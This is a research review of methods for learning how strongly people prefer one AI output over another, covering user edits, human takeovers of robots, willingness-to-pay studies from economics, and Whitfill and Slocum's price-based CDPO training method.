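People who use writing assistants edit the drafts anyway, so the developer can collect their edits for free. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, measure the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turns the draft into the user's version. Their method, CIPHER, prompts a language model to describe the preference that would explain an edit, such as "bullet points". For a new document, it retrieves the descriptions from similar documents and adds them to the prompt.

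The main experiments used GPT-4 to simulate a user with a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles or news told as stories for young children. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 documents, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Showing the model five similar past edits | 38,560 | 32,405 |
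| CIPHER, with five similar past documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Telling the model the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

In a small check, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits in 73% of pairs. Three other people edited summaries to fit a preference that the researchers gave them. On average, they changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in summaries written using that preference.

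CIPHER learns what the user wants but not how strongly they want it. It uses edit distance only to decide whether an edit is large enough to need a new explanation, and the researchers use edit distance to score the results. The experiments also can't show whether longer edits reflect stronger preferences, because the edits came from GPT-4, which doesn't get tired and edited every draft it judged to violate the hidden preference, however small the gain.

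A successor, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), trains the language model itself on user edits. An edit can serve as a preference for the new version over the old, as an example of a good answer, or as a cost equal to the edit distance. Only the cost reflects how large the edit was. A draft that the user leaves unchanged has a cost of zero, whether they liked it or never read it.

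### Forty words and three

Suppose the nurse uses a writing assistant for a staff newsletter and a leaflet for patients. She rewrites 40 words of the newsletter and 3 words of the leaflet. If edit distance measured strength of preference, she would have minded the newsletter's faults about 13 times as much as the leaflet's. The table lists five explanations that fit the same edits.

| Explanation | Newsletter, 40 words | Leaflet, 3 words | What follows |
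|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | She disliked the tone throughout | She disliked one phrase | The newsletter's faults mattered more |
| A fault that is easy to fix | The tone was a little dull | The dose was ten times too high | The leaflet's fault mattered far more |
| Skill | She rewrote chatty prose at 2 seconds a word | She spent a minute checking each medical term | The edits were worth at least 80 seconds and 180 seconds |
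| Habit | She puts every newsletter into her own words | She has no such habit with leaflets | The 40 words reveal little about this draft |
| Inattention | She read all of it | She stopped after the first paragraph | Faults in the rest of the leaflet could be serious |

The second row would be a problem even if the developer could measure effort perfectly. Lower bounds of 40 and 3 are consistent with strengths of 41 and 3,000, so they don't show which preference is stronger. Edit distance is also a poor measure of effort. Deleting a 40-word paragraph takes a moment but counts as at least 40 edits, while correcting a single number may take an hour of research.

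A developer could separate some of these explanations by randomly varying the effort a correction takes, as one would vary a cash price. If the assistant offered some users a one-click rewrite and made others type, users with weak preferences about tone would act on them mainly in the one-click group, while nearly everyone who noticed a dangerous dose would correct it in either group. The developer could also include test drafts with known errors to measure how closely people read.

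### Taking over, or not

Some methods for training robots do include effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a person who watches a robot and can take over the controls at any moment. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. The chance that they take over is

P(take over) = Φ((gain − c) / σ)

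where the gain is the value of the person's action minus the expected value of the robot's, c is the effort of taking over, and σ is the amount of noise. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which takes the place of the logistic function. In their example, people are more likely to take over from a robot that is about to hit a glass jar than a plastic one, because a broken jar is a bigger loss.

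MILE trains the robot by maximizing the likelihood of the observed data, including both the takeovers and the moments without one. Inaction can therefore be informative. For example, suppose c and σ are both 1, and taking over gains 2 if the jar is glass and 0 if it is plastic. The person then takes over 84% of the time for glass and 16% for plastic. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to glass and plastic and the person does nothing, the probability of glass falls from 50% to 16%.

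If the person is looking away half the time, doing nothing lowers the chance of glass only to 39%. A takeover still raises it to 84%, because someone who takes over must have been watching. Inattention weakens the evidence from inaction much more than the evidence from action, and MILE's formula has no term for inattention.

The formula estimates the size of each gain, so in principle MILE recovers the strength of a preference. But Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and σ by hand, using values of c from 3 to 150 across tasks. If c were 10 too high, every estimated gain would also be 10 too high. They tested whether the robot succeeded and whether the formula predicted takeovers, but not whether the estimated gains were the right size.

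In simulations of four tasks, MILE matched or beat five baselines, including HG-DAgger, a standard method that trains a robot to copy what the person does during takeovers. The simulated people decided when to take over using MILE's own formula, which probably helped it. With one real person supervising, a robot arm learned to put a block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while the baselines barely improved. In another study with ten people, who were in control about 30–40% of the time, MILE predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

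### When people step in

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) points out that most research learns from a correction after it happens and ignores why the person made it at that moment. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over, using eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. For each task, they trained a reference model to estimate how good every situation and action was. If people respond to the gain available at each moment, as in MILE, the robot's actions should score worse than usual when people take over. The actions scored about the same as usual, and people took over when the robot had made no progress for a while. Korkmaz and Bıyık had listed the lack of such timing as a limitation of their model.

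People may still be weighing gains against effort. Someone who waits may hope that the robot will recover and save them the trouble. But then inaction doesn't set a reliable upper bound on how much a person cares, because someone who does nothing may care a great deal and still hope the robot will recover.

The takeovers were also imperfect. In the same situations, the fully trained robot tended to choose actions that the reference model rated at least as highly as the person's. A correction therefore shows only that someone expected an improvement. However, the ratings reflected success at the task, and participants may have cared about other things, such as how the robot moved.

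Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use takeovers only as hints about what the robot should try. Their method gives a fixed bonus to whatever the person did, and the bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. When four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks, the method outperformed those it was compared with. With one person supervising real robots, it raised success rates by 10 to 50% and reduced human effort by almost 30%. *Res-HIL* (2026) instead penalizes the robot's actions just before a takeover, the last one most heavily. Its designers set the penalty so that it would not outweigh the reward for success. Both methods capture the direction of a preference but not its strength, because they treat a takeover that prevents a disaster the same as one that hurries along a slow robot.

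Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) make the most direct use of upper and lower bounds in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They assume that a robot's errors add up over a short period and that the person steps in when the total passes a threshold, which is higher when the person is distracted. After each intervention, the person reports the threshold on a four-point scale, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash they failed to prevent).

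If someone steps in at a threshold of 3 during one stretch of driving but doesn't step in at a threshold of 1 during another, the errors total more than 3 in the first stretch and less than 1 in the second, so the first is worse. If they step in at 1 during the first stretch and don't at 3 during the second, the first total is more than 1 and the second is less than 3, so either stretch could be worse. The method keeps only the comparisons that show which stretch is worse and uses them to train a Bradley-Terry model of how bad errors are.

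The researchers had human experts supervise simulated cars, but didn't report how many experts took part. On a highway, cars trained with the method crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The difference was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%).

The comparisons still gave only an order. When Zhu and colleagues trained on them alone, 99% of highway runs failed, so they also trained the model to penalize each action by its distance from what the expert would have done. That gives errors a size, but the size comes from an assumption about driving and not from how much the expert cared. The experts also reported how late they had stepped in. When the researchers replaced these reports with the thresholds they had asked the experts to aim for, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%. Nearly half of the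 improvement over HG-DAgger therefore depended on a graded label that took the experts little effort to give.

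## How accurately does willingness to pay measure preference strength?

Willingness to pay tracks preferences for ordinary goods fairly well, even when nobody has to pay. It is less reliable for improvements that are large, unfamiliar or moral, and correcting a chatbot's dangerous answer can be all three. Most of the evidence comes from economists and marketing researchers, who have compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay for things such as strawberries and hunting permits. They have also used surveys known as contingent valuation to ask people to price goods that aren't sold, such as cleaner lakes.

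### Five ways to ask for a price

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) distinguishes direct methods, in which people answer a question about price, from indirect ones, in which researchers calculate willingness to pay from choices between products. The table shows the main methods.

| Method | What the person does | Does real payment follow? |
|---|---|---|
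| Open question | Names the most they would pay | No |
| Yes-or-no offer | Accepts or refuses a given price | Usually not |
| Choice experiment | Chooses repeatedly between products with different features and prices | Only if the researchers carry out one of the choices |
| Second-price auction | Bids against other people; the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid | Yes |
| Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure | Bids against a randomly drawn price | Yes |

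People do best to bid their true value in a second-price auction, for the same reason as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

Choice experiments, which marketing researchers call conjoint analysis, need an extra calculation to produce WTP. Researchers fit a model that gives a value to each feature, much as a reward model does, as well as to the price and the option of buying nothing. Suppose the model gives a pizza a value of 5 and buying nothing a value of 2, and each euro of the price subtracts 0.25. The person should buy the pizza as long as 5 − 0.25p is at least 2, so their WTP is €12. If adding jalapeños raises the pizza's value to 5.5, their WTP rises to €14, so the jalapeños are worth €2 to them.

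Yes-or-no offers are easy to answer, but the average WTP they imply can depend heavily on a few people who accept very high prices. If 10% of people say yes at every price between $500 and $1,000, that range alone adds $50 to the average. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) checked for this problem by seeing how much their estimates changed when they left out the answers to their highest price, $1,000.

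### Stated amounts and real payments

When no money changes hands, people usually say they would pay more than they really would. Economists call the difference "hypothetical bias", and several meta-analyses have estimated its size. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used 28 studies that had measured stated and real willingness to pay in the same way. Schmidt and Bijmolt used 77 studies of private goods and services. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covered 50 papers, and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2019) covered 87 studies.

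| Meta-analysis | Comparisons or observations | Stated amount divided by real payment |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 | Average 1.21 |
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 159 | Average 3.2 |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462 | About 2 |

The averages differ so much partly because a few studies found very large overstatement. In the data of Murphy and colleagues, the ten largest ratios averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme results. For example, ratios of 1, 1 and 8 have an ordinary average of 3.3 but average 2 by this method. Schmidt and Bijmolt also dropped two extreme results and left out public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Murphy and colleagues found some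 evidence that people overstate more for public goods, but this finding depended on which other factors the analysis included.

Researchers can reduce the overstatement in hypothetical answers without charging anyone. Some warn participants that people tend to exaggerate, some remind them of their budgets, and others adjust for how sure people are of their answers. Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that had tried such methods and also reported uncorrected results. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 2.66 without a correction and 1.18 with one.

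All these comparisons treat real payments as people's true WTP, but those payments also depend on how researchers collect them. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of stated to real WTP was about 20% higher in studies that let people practice in mock auctions before bidding for real. Their model predicts that when people are asked directly what they would pay for a convenience good, stated WTP exceeds real WTP by 33% with practice and by 9% when researchers only explain the procedure. Practice may have led people to bid less, or those studies may have differed in some other way. Either is a reason not to treat a single real bid as an exact measure of what something is worth to the bidder.

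### Which errors change a ranking?

If everyone doubled every price, a developer could still use the prices to choose between models, because their ratios wouldn't change. A safer dose priced at $20 instead of $10 would still be priced 100 times as high as a better story priced at 20 cents instead of 10 cents. Errors that vary between items are more harmful because they can make a less important improvement look like the more important one.

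Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people who were asked directly overstated their WTP by about 9% for convenience goods, which buyers choose with little thought, and by about 28% for specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to choose. If people overstated their WTP for improvements to AI answers by the same amounts, WTP would rank two improvements in the wrong order only if their real values were within about 17% of each other. That would matter for close calls, but not for a choice between avoiding a dangerous medical error and slightly improving the style of an essay.

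Overstatement also grows with the amount. The curve that Murphy and colleagues fitted to their data predicts a real payment of $3.89 when people state $7.18, and $10.24 when they state $26.55. Real payments still rise with stated amounts, so overstatement doesn't change the order of any two items, but it can change which of two totals is larger. Suppose model A gives a better answer to one prompt, which people price at $26.55, and model B gives better answers to three prompts, which people price at $7.18 each. Model A has the higher stated total, $26.55 to $21.54, but the curve predicts that people would actually pay more for model B's answers, $11.67 to $10.24.

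Chance may explain some of this pattern, since the highest stated amounts will tend to come from studies whose participants happened to exaggerate most. A developer could still apply a correction, but it would have to be based on data about AI answers, because a curve fitted to data on juicers and hunting permits may not suit them.

Stated amounts contain a lot of information about relative value. The same curve accounted for 83% of the variation in real payments, measured on a logarithmic scale. Murphy and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Richard Carson and others, which found a correlation of 0.89 between values from surveys and values inferred from people's behavior. These are easy tests, however, because the goods varied so much in value. The stated amounts in Murphy and colleagues' data ranged from 8 cents to $301, and even a crude method can tell a cheap good from an expensive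 one. The figures also describe group averages, so they don't show that one person's stated prices are equally accurate.

### Do real stakes improve predictions?

In 2005, Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty tested whether choice experiments predict behavior better when the choices are real. They asked people to choose between Chinese dinners with different features and prices. One group's choices were hypothetical. The other group knew that the researchers would pick one of their choices at random and carry it out, so they had a reason to treat each choice as a real purchase. The researchers then used each person's choices to predict which of 20 dinners, if any, that person would pick in a separate test. They were right for 26% of the first group and 48% of the second, compared with about 5% for guessing.

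Predicting which dinner someone will pick is a better test of preference strength than checking whether a reward model agrees with a pairwise label, because the model has to estimate whether a feature is worth its extra cost to that person. But each group had only about 27 people, so the difference amounts to about six correct predictions.

Other researchers have repeated the test with different products. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 comparisons published between 2005 and 2019. The table shows six of them.

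| Product and year | Options in the test | People per group | Correct predictions, hypothetical choices | Correct predictions, real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dinner, 2005 | 20 or none | 27 | 26% | 48% |
| Snacks, 2005 | 30 or none | 30 | 13% | 18% |
| iPod shuffle, 2007 | 16 or none | 25 | 21% | 34% |
| Weekend trip, 2010 | 9 | 43 | 24% | 41% |
| Music streaming, 2016 | 3 or none | 478 | 49% | 59% |
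| Smartwatch, 2019 | 12 or none | 263 | 24% | 33% |

Real stakes improved predictions in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In another, they helped at first but made no difference in a second test two weeks later, and in the remaining one they lowered accuracy from 90% to 89%. The two largest studies, on music streaming and smartwatches, found improvements of 9 or 10 percentage points, less than half the improvement for Chinese dinners.

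Stakes can be cheap to provide. In the smartwatch study, each participant had only a 1-in-500 chance of a real reward. In the music study, the researchers told participants that their choices could have consequences but never carried any out. A developer could similarly attach real consequences to one label in several hundred. If annotators discovered that no labels had real consequences, though, they would have little reason to believe the next offer.

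Better-designed questions can improve the accuracy of willingness-to-pay estimates as much as real stakes can. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues compared standard choice experiments with an adaptive version, in which each person designs an ideal product, rules out unacceptable ones, and then chooses between the remaining products in a knockout tournament. They tested both versions with and without real stakes in an online experiment on food processors, with about 105 people in each group.

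| Test | Standard, hypothetical | Standard, real stakes | Adaptive, hypothetical | Adaptive, real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of ten products | 19% | 26% | 38% | 41% |
| Choice of six products | 26% | 34% | 39% | 50% |
| Choice of six products or none | 23% | 37% | 35% | 46% |

Combining adaptive questions with real stakes was the most accurate method in each test, but it also took people the longest. Adaptive questions without real stakes were more accurate than standard questions with real stakes in the first two tests and slightly less accurate in the third.

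The researchers also used the answers to predict how often a separate group of people would choose each product. Adding real stakes to the standard questions reduced the average error of these predictions in three tests and increased it in two. Real stakes may therefore be more useful for learning what each person wants than for estimating a whole population's preferences, which is what a single reward model does.

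Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found that people with something at stake spent longer on their decisions but did not necessarily have more consistent preferences. So part of the benefit of giving choices real consequences is that people are more attentive, which a developer might also achieve by asking fewer or more interesting questions.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known failure of contingent valuation is its insensitivity to quantity. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected government agencies to use a contingent valuation survey to price the damage. It hired Desvousges and colleagues to study whether such surveys could be trusted. They asked separate groups of people what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The amounts did not rise reliably with the number of birds. Kevin Boyle,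 a member of the team, later wrote that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how the team studied them.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar argument in the 1980s. He reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in just the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of the province. With Jack Knetsch, he later suggested that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that a small cause could provide about as much satisfaction as a large one.

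Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defended contingent valuation surveys. He accepted that respondents in some of them ignore quantity, but he blamed poor design and argued that researchers can usually avoid the problem. Critics had said that almost nobody else had tested for it with separate groups, but he pointed to more than 30 such tests. He also reexamined Kahneman's graph and estimated that people would pay about 50% more for all of Ontario's lakes than for Muskoka's. Kahneman had published no statistical test of the difference, and his figures came from a short telephone survey that gave people very little information about what they would get for their money.

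Carson describes several ways in which people can reasonably give the same price for different quantities:

- They may not believe the plan will deliver what it promises. Someone who expects a program to save few birds whatever its target has no reason to pay more for a larger target.
- They may take a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger, and price clean water in general when the question is about one lake.
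- They may think that the smaller purchase includes the larger one. If a survey offers to buy a habitat in order to protect two endangered species, and five live there, people may assume that all five will be safe.

Annotators could make any of these mistakes. Someone deciding how much to pay to correct one dangerous answer about a dose may be thinking about AI safety in general, or may assume that a model that gets this dose right will get similar doses right too.

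Carson also argues that a payment reflects economic value whatever its motive. If people really would pay for moral satisfaction, the payment reflects what that satisfaction is worth to them, as with any other purchase. This is a good reply to the claim that such payments are not economic values, but it is little help to a developer comparing two safety improvements, because people who pay for the satisfaction of supporting safety might pay the same for both.

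Economists also disagree about how much more people should pay for a larger quantity. Carson notes that, without strong added assumptions, theory predicts only that they should not pay less. Saving the first few thousand birds may matter more to someone than saving the next few thousand, and nobody can pay more than they have. A survey in which people pay 50% more to save 100 times as many birds would therefore be consistent with the theory. Reward learning needs a stricter test because it requires the sizes of gains as well as their order.

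Contingent valuation remains controversial after thousands of studies, according to the OECD. The economist Jerry Hausman, a long-standing critic, called it "hopeless" in 2012.

### The first price and the next

People with no price in mind may start from whatever number is at hand, which psychologists call anchoring. Schmidt and Bijmolt cite work by Dan Ariely and others on "coherent arbitrariness", in which people make their first decision more or less at random and then keep later ones consistent with it. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest this as one reason why choice experiments, which require many decisions in a row, overstated real WTP by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. The type of question may matter too. In *Hitting the bullseye*, Schmidt, Steiner and colleagues use anchoring to study how errors arise in answers to open and closed price questions.

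Suppose one annotator arbitrarily prices a corrected comma at 10 cents, then prices a better story at $1 and a safer dose at $50. Another prices the same three improvements at $1, $10 and $500. Their relative prices are the same, so the arbitrary starting point does no harm if the developer looks at each person separately. But if the developer adds up prices across annotators, the second will have ten times as much influence as the first.

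Price anchors that vary from item to item could distort even one person's relative prices. If an interface suggested $5 for some improvements and $50 for others, a person might offer more for the second group even if they valued both equally. Using the same price scale for every item would avoid this, and drawing the suggested prices at random would avoid it on average.

Earlier purchases can change what someone offers for later ones, even if they make no mistake. Carson explains that people should usually pay less for a good if they have already bought others that serve a similar purpose, because they have less money left and less need for it. An annotator who has just paid to correct three medical answers may offer less for a fourth. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by carrying out only one randomly chosen purchase, so no earlier purchase used up money needed for a later one.

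### Buying and selling

A person may ask much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A developer could measure the same preference by giving an annotator the worse answer and asking how much they would pay for the better one, or by giving them the better answer and asking how much they would want to be paid to take the worse one.

The gap between buying and selling prices need not be a mistake. Someone with $200 to spend can't pay more than $200 to avoid a dangerous dose, but they can demand any amount to accept it. Carson cites the economist Michael Hanemann, who showed in 1991 that the two prices need not be close when the choice is about the quantity of a good rather than its price. The gap could be largest for serious harms, because money is a poor substitute for avoiding them.

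An annotator might pay $1 for a gentler answer but want $3 to give it up. A developer who used buying prices for some prompts and selling prices for others could therefore make one improvement look three times as valuable as an equally important one. Using only buying prices would avoid that inconsistency, but it could understate the preferences with the largest gaps between the two prices, which are probably the ones that matter most.

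People may exaggerate more when they state selling prices than when they state buying prices, but the evidence is weak. An earlier meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet reported this difference, but Murphy and colleagues found that it rested on only eight observations of selling prices. Two of these came from a single study that used different methods for the stated and real prices, and they were at least 17 times as large as the average of the others. Without those two, the difference was no longer reliable. Murphy and colleagues left selling prices out of their own analysis because there were too few studies.

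### Refusing to name a price

Some people value an improvement but answer "$0" or skip the question because they object to being asked to pay. Economists call these protest answers. For example, a respondent may think the polluter should pay to clean a lake, or that a company should correct dangerous AI answers at its own expense.

Suppose 100 people are asked what they would pay for a correction. 80 of them value it at $5 and say so. The other 20 value it at $50 but write "$0" because they think the company should pay. The average answer is $4. If the researchers recognize the protest answers and exclude them, the average rises to $5, but the true average value is $14. Excluding protests gives the right average only if the people who protest value the correction about as much as everyone else does, and they may well value it more.

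Asking people why they wrote "$0" would separate most protests from real indifference. But it would not produce a price for someone who thinks a chatbot must never help a stalker find a victim, and that no amount of money would make up for it. If a developer recorded this person's refusal to name a price as zero, the strongest objection in the data would look like no preference at all. A very large number would also be wrong, because enough small improvements in style would outweigh it. The developer could instead treat the refusal as a reason to consider a fixed rule against such answers, separate from the sum of rewards.

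### Pricing a better answer

A developer can charge for the better of two chatbot answers and deliver it immediately, because both already exist when an annotator compares them. Many of the products that researchers study lack this advantage. A company pricing an invention, for example, often has to rely on stated WTP because it has nothing to sell yet.

Real bids measure preference strength only if the annotator wants the answer. A pharmacist paid to check the answer to a stranger's question about a dose has no personal use for the correct answer and might reasonably bid nothing for it. Asking what the correction is worth to the patient or the developer would be more relevant, but that price would be hypothetical. Real stakes are therefore easiest to arrange when users judge outputs for their own emails or travel plans, and hardest when the outputs could harm other people.

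General exaggeration is the least harmful error for ranking one person's preferences, because it multiplies every price by about the same amount. Differences between types of product are also fairly harmless if they are as small as Schmidt and Bijmolt found. The most damaging error would be failing to distinguish moderate improvements from very large ones. In the earlier three-prompt example, the better medical answer is worth 100 and each of the two better writing samples is worth 0.2. If an annotator priced the medical answer at only 1.5 times the price of each writing sample, the two small improvements would outweigh it by 2 to 1.5, and the developer would choose the model that makes the dangerous error.

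Annotators would be especially likely to make this mistake if they had to price an error that reaches more people than they can easily picture, such as 200,000 users instead of 2,000. A developer could instead ask how much they would pay to prevent one harmful answer, then multiply that amount by an estimate of how many people would receive it. This assumes that each case counts equally, but a developer who adds up rewards across answers already assumes that.

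## What happens when annotators put prices on better answers?

Annotators can price better answers quickly, and a language model trained on their prices seems to make somewhat better trade-offs than one trained on plain labels. Whitfill and Slocum found this in 2025 using 25,000 judgments, which they published as the CardinalPrefs dataset. The annotators stated prices but never paid them, so the study tests a more detailed free label rather than costly feedback. It also leaves open whether grades such as "much better" would have worked as well.

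### Collecting the prices

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had labeled chatbot answers before, for about $15 an hour. For each prompt, the annotators put the better answer on top and typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. According to the instructions, at any higher price they should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse answer. Naming a price added 6–10% to the time each item took. In the time they spent producing 25,000 prices, the annotators could have produced only about 26,500 to 27,500 plain labels.

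For some of the judgments, annotators treated one reference improvement as worth 1 and valued the others relative to it, instead of in money. Whitfill and Slocum included both kinds of judgment to make the dataset as large as possible.

The researchers would ideally have charged annotators for some of the better answers, but thought this too difficult to arrange for a language model. They relied instead on the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues, which they read as showing that what people say they would pay is not very different from what they actually pay. If annotators do overstate what they would pay, it matters little here as long as they do so similarly for every improvement.

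A bigger worry is that Whitfill and Slocum paid annotators bonuses for accuracy, measured by agreement with other annotators. Someone who wants the bonus should pick the answer they expect others to prefer, even if they prefer the other one. On a small set of shared pairs, annotators agreed about 67% of the time. Only one person labeled each training pair, so a high price could reflect a large improvement or an annotator who tends to enter large numbers.

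To reduce the second problem, Whitfill and Slocum scaled each annotator's prices by their spread. If one annotator's prices are all ten times another's, dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation makes the two sets identical. But scaling can also remove real differences. If a nurse labels mostly medical answers at $1 to $50, and a novelist labels mostly stories at 10 cents to $5, a $5 improvement in a story will count about as much as a $50 improvement in a medical answer. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would prevent this.

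### From prices to rewards

Whitfill and Slocum treat each price as the correct gap in reward between two answers. They train a reward model to minimize the squared difference between the gap it predicts and the price, which is the same as using a grade as a regression target. They also propose CDPO, a cardinal version of DPO. Like DPO, it computes the gap d from the language model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model.

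CDPO's loss is (d − price)², and DPO's is −log σ(d). At the start of training, the new model is the same as the starting model, so every gap d is zero. The table shows the loss at that point for a $5 pair and a 10-cent pair, counting one dollar as one unit of reward. The "pull" is again how fast the loss falls as the gap widens.

| Pair | DPO loss | DPO pull | CDPO loss | CDPO pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
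| $5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 25 | 10 |
| $0.10 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

DPO treats the $5 pair and the 10-cent pair identically, while CDPO pulls 50 times as hard on the $5 pair. This matters when the model can't improve on both. Suppose any change that widens the gap on one $5 pair narrows it by the same amount on two 10-cent pairs. DPO's total loss is lowest at a gap of −0.7 on the $5 pair, so the model learns to give the worse answer there and the better answer on the other two. CDPO's loss is lowest at a gap of (5 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 3 = 1.6, so the model gets the $5 pair right.

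Squared error also makes CDPO sensitive to mistakes. If an annotator types $500 instead of $5, that label pulls on the model 100 times as strongly, and one such error could outweigh many carefully chosen prices.

The impossibility theorem for plain labels doesn't apply to prices, because the nurse would name a different price for the safer dose than the novelist would for the better story. Whitfill and Slocum proved that, under certain assumptions, fitting rewards to prices and then choosing the model with the highest expected reward always yields the most preferred of the available models.

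One assumption, called full coverage, is that the prices link all the possible answers to each prompt. If an annotator would pay $2 to get answer B instead of A, and $3 to get C instead of B, then C is worth $5 more than A, even if nobody compared A and C directly. The prices don't have to link answers to different prompts, because dollars already give all prompts a common unit. But a language model can write far more answers than anyone could price, so in practice a reward model has to estimate most of the values from similar answers.

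The proof also assumes that value is linear in money, which is reasonable for a choice between 10 cents and $5 but not for an improvement worth all of someone's savings to them. The prices must be accurate, and the annotator's preferences among models must satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice.

### Choosing between two models

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments. One used real prices but reduced training to choosing a mix of two models, in any proportion. The two models in each comparison differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which they preferred overall. The researchers then checked whether training gave more weight to the model that the annotator preferred.

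In this setup, changing the mixture shifts the gaps on all three prompts by the same amount, as in the example with one $5 pair and two 10-cent pairs. DPO therefore favors the model that wins more labels, and CDPO favors the model with the higher total price. The experiment tests whether adding up the three prices predicts a person's choice of model better than counting the three labels.

CDPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 comparisons, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The whole difference comes from the 48 comparisons in which they disagreed. In 12 of these, the annotator liked the two models equally, and both methods were counted as right. CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36, and DPO in 4.

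This is good evidence that stated prices contain information about preference strength that plain labels leave out. The experiment is also the only one of the three that measured people's preferences between whole models, which is what the theory is about. But the size of the advantage is uncertain. The 401 comparisons came from a handful of people, who could have added up their prices if they remembered them. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect, especially if the pilot data stay in the sample.

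### Training on simulated prices

The next experiment used realistic training but simulated preferences. A reward model scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, and Whitfill and Slocum treated its scores as the true values. CDPO used the exact difference in score for each pair, while DPO used only which answer scored higher. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method and had the reward model score each version's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

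The average score was 50% higher with CDPO than with DPO, measured from the starting model's score as zero. The two methods did about equally well on held-out pairs with small differences in score, and CDPO did better on pairs with medium and large differences. CDPO also scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would be the better choice even if collecting prices were so expensive that a developer could get only a tenth as many prices as pairwise labels, though the step counts support a ratio closer to a seventh.

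The experiment shows how much prices could help if annotators made no errors. Real annotators agree on the better answer only two-thirds of the time, so they will not report the size of every difference exactly. The setup also disadvantaged DPO, because the simulated annotators never picked the worse answer, which left no mistakes from which DPO could infer the strength of a preference. The researchers also trained CDPO on the same scores they used to evaluate it.

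### Training on real prices

In the last experiment, Whitfill and Slocum repeated this training on the real prices in CardinalPrefs. They measured how often each trained model favored the answer an annotator had preferred on pairs held out from training.

They also calculated accuracy with each pair weighted by its price. If a model gets a $5 pair right and a 10-cent pair wrong, its plain accuracy is 50%, but its price-weighted accuracy is 5 / 5.10, or 98%. As a check independent of the annotators' prices, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate from 1 to 10 how important the difference between the answers in each pair was, and classify it as mainly substance or style.

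| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Accuracy on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was no more accurate overall, but it did better on expensive and substantive pairs and worse on matters of style, which fits the theory. The price-weighted result is the least surprising, because CDPO trained on prices from the same annotators. CDPO also came out 3 points ahead on Claude's ratings, which are more independent.

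However, all of these figures are close to chance. Both models favored the better answer less than half the time when the answers differed in substance. The style figures match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so they may be based on very few pairs. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for this experiment.

The results also changed a lot with β, the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

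| β | Plain accuracy, DPO | Plain accuracy, CDPO | Price-weighted, DPO | Price-weighted, CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 (main results) | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

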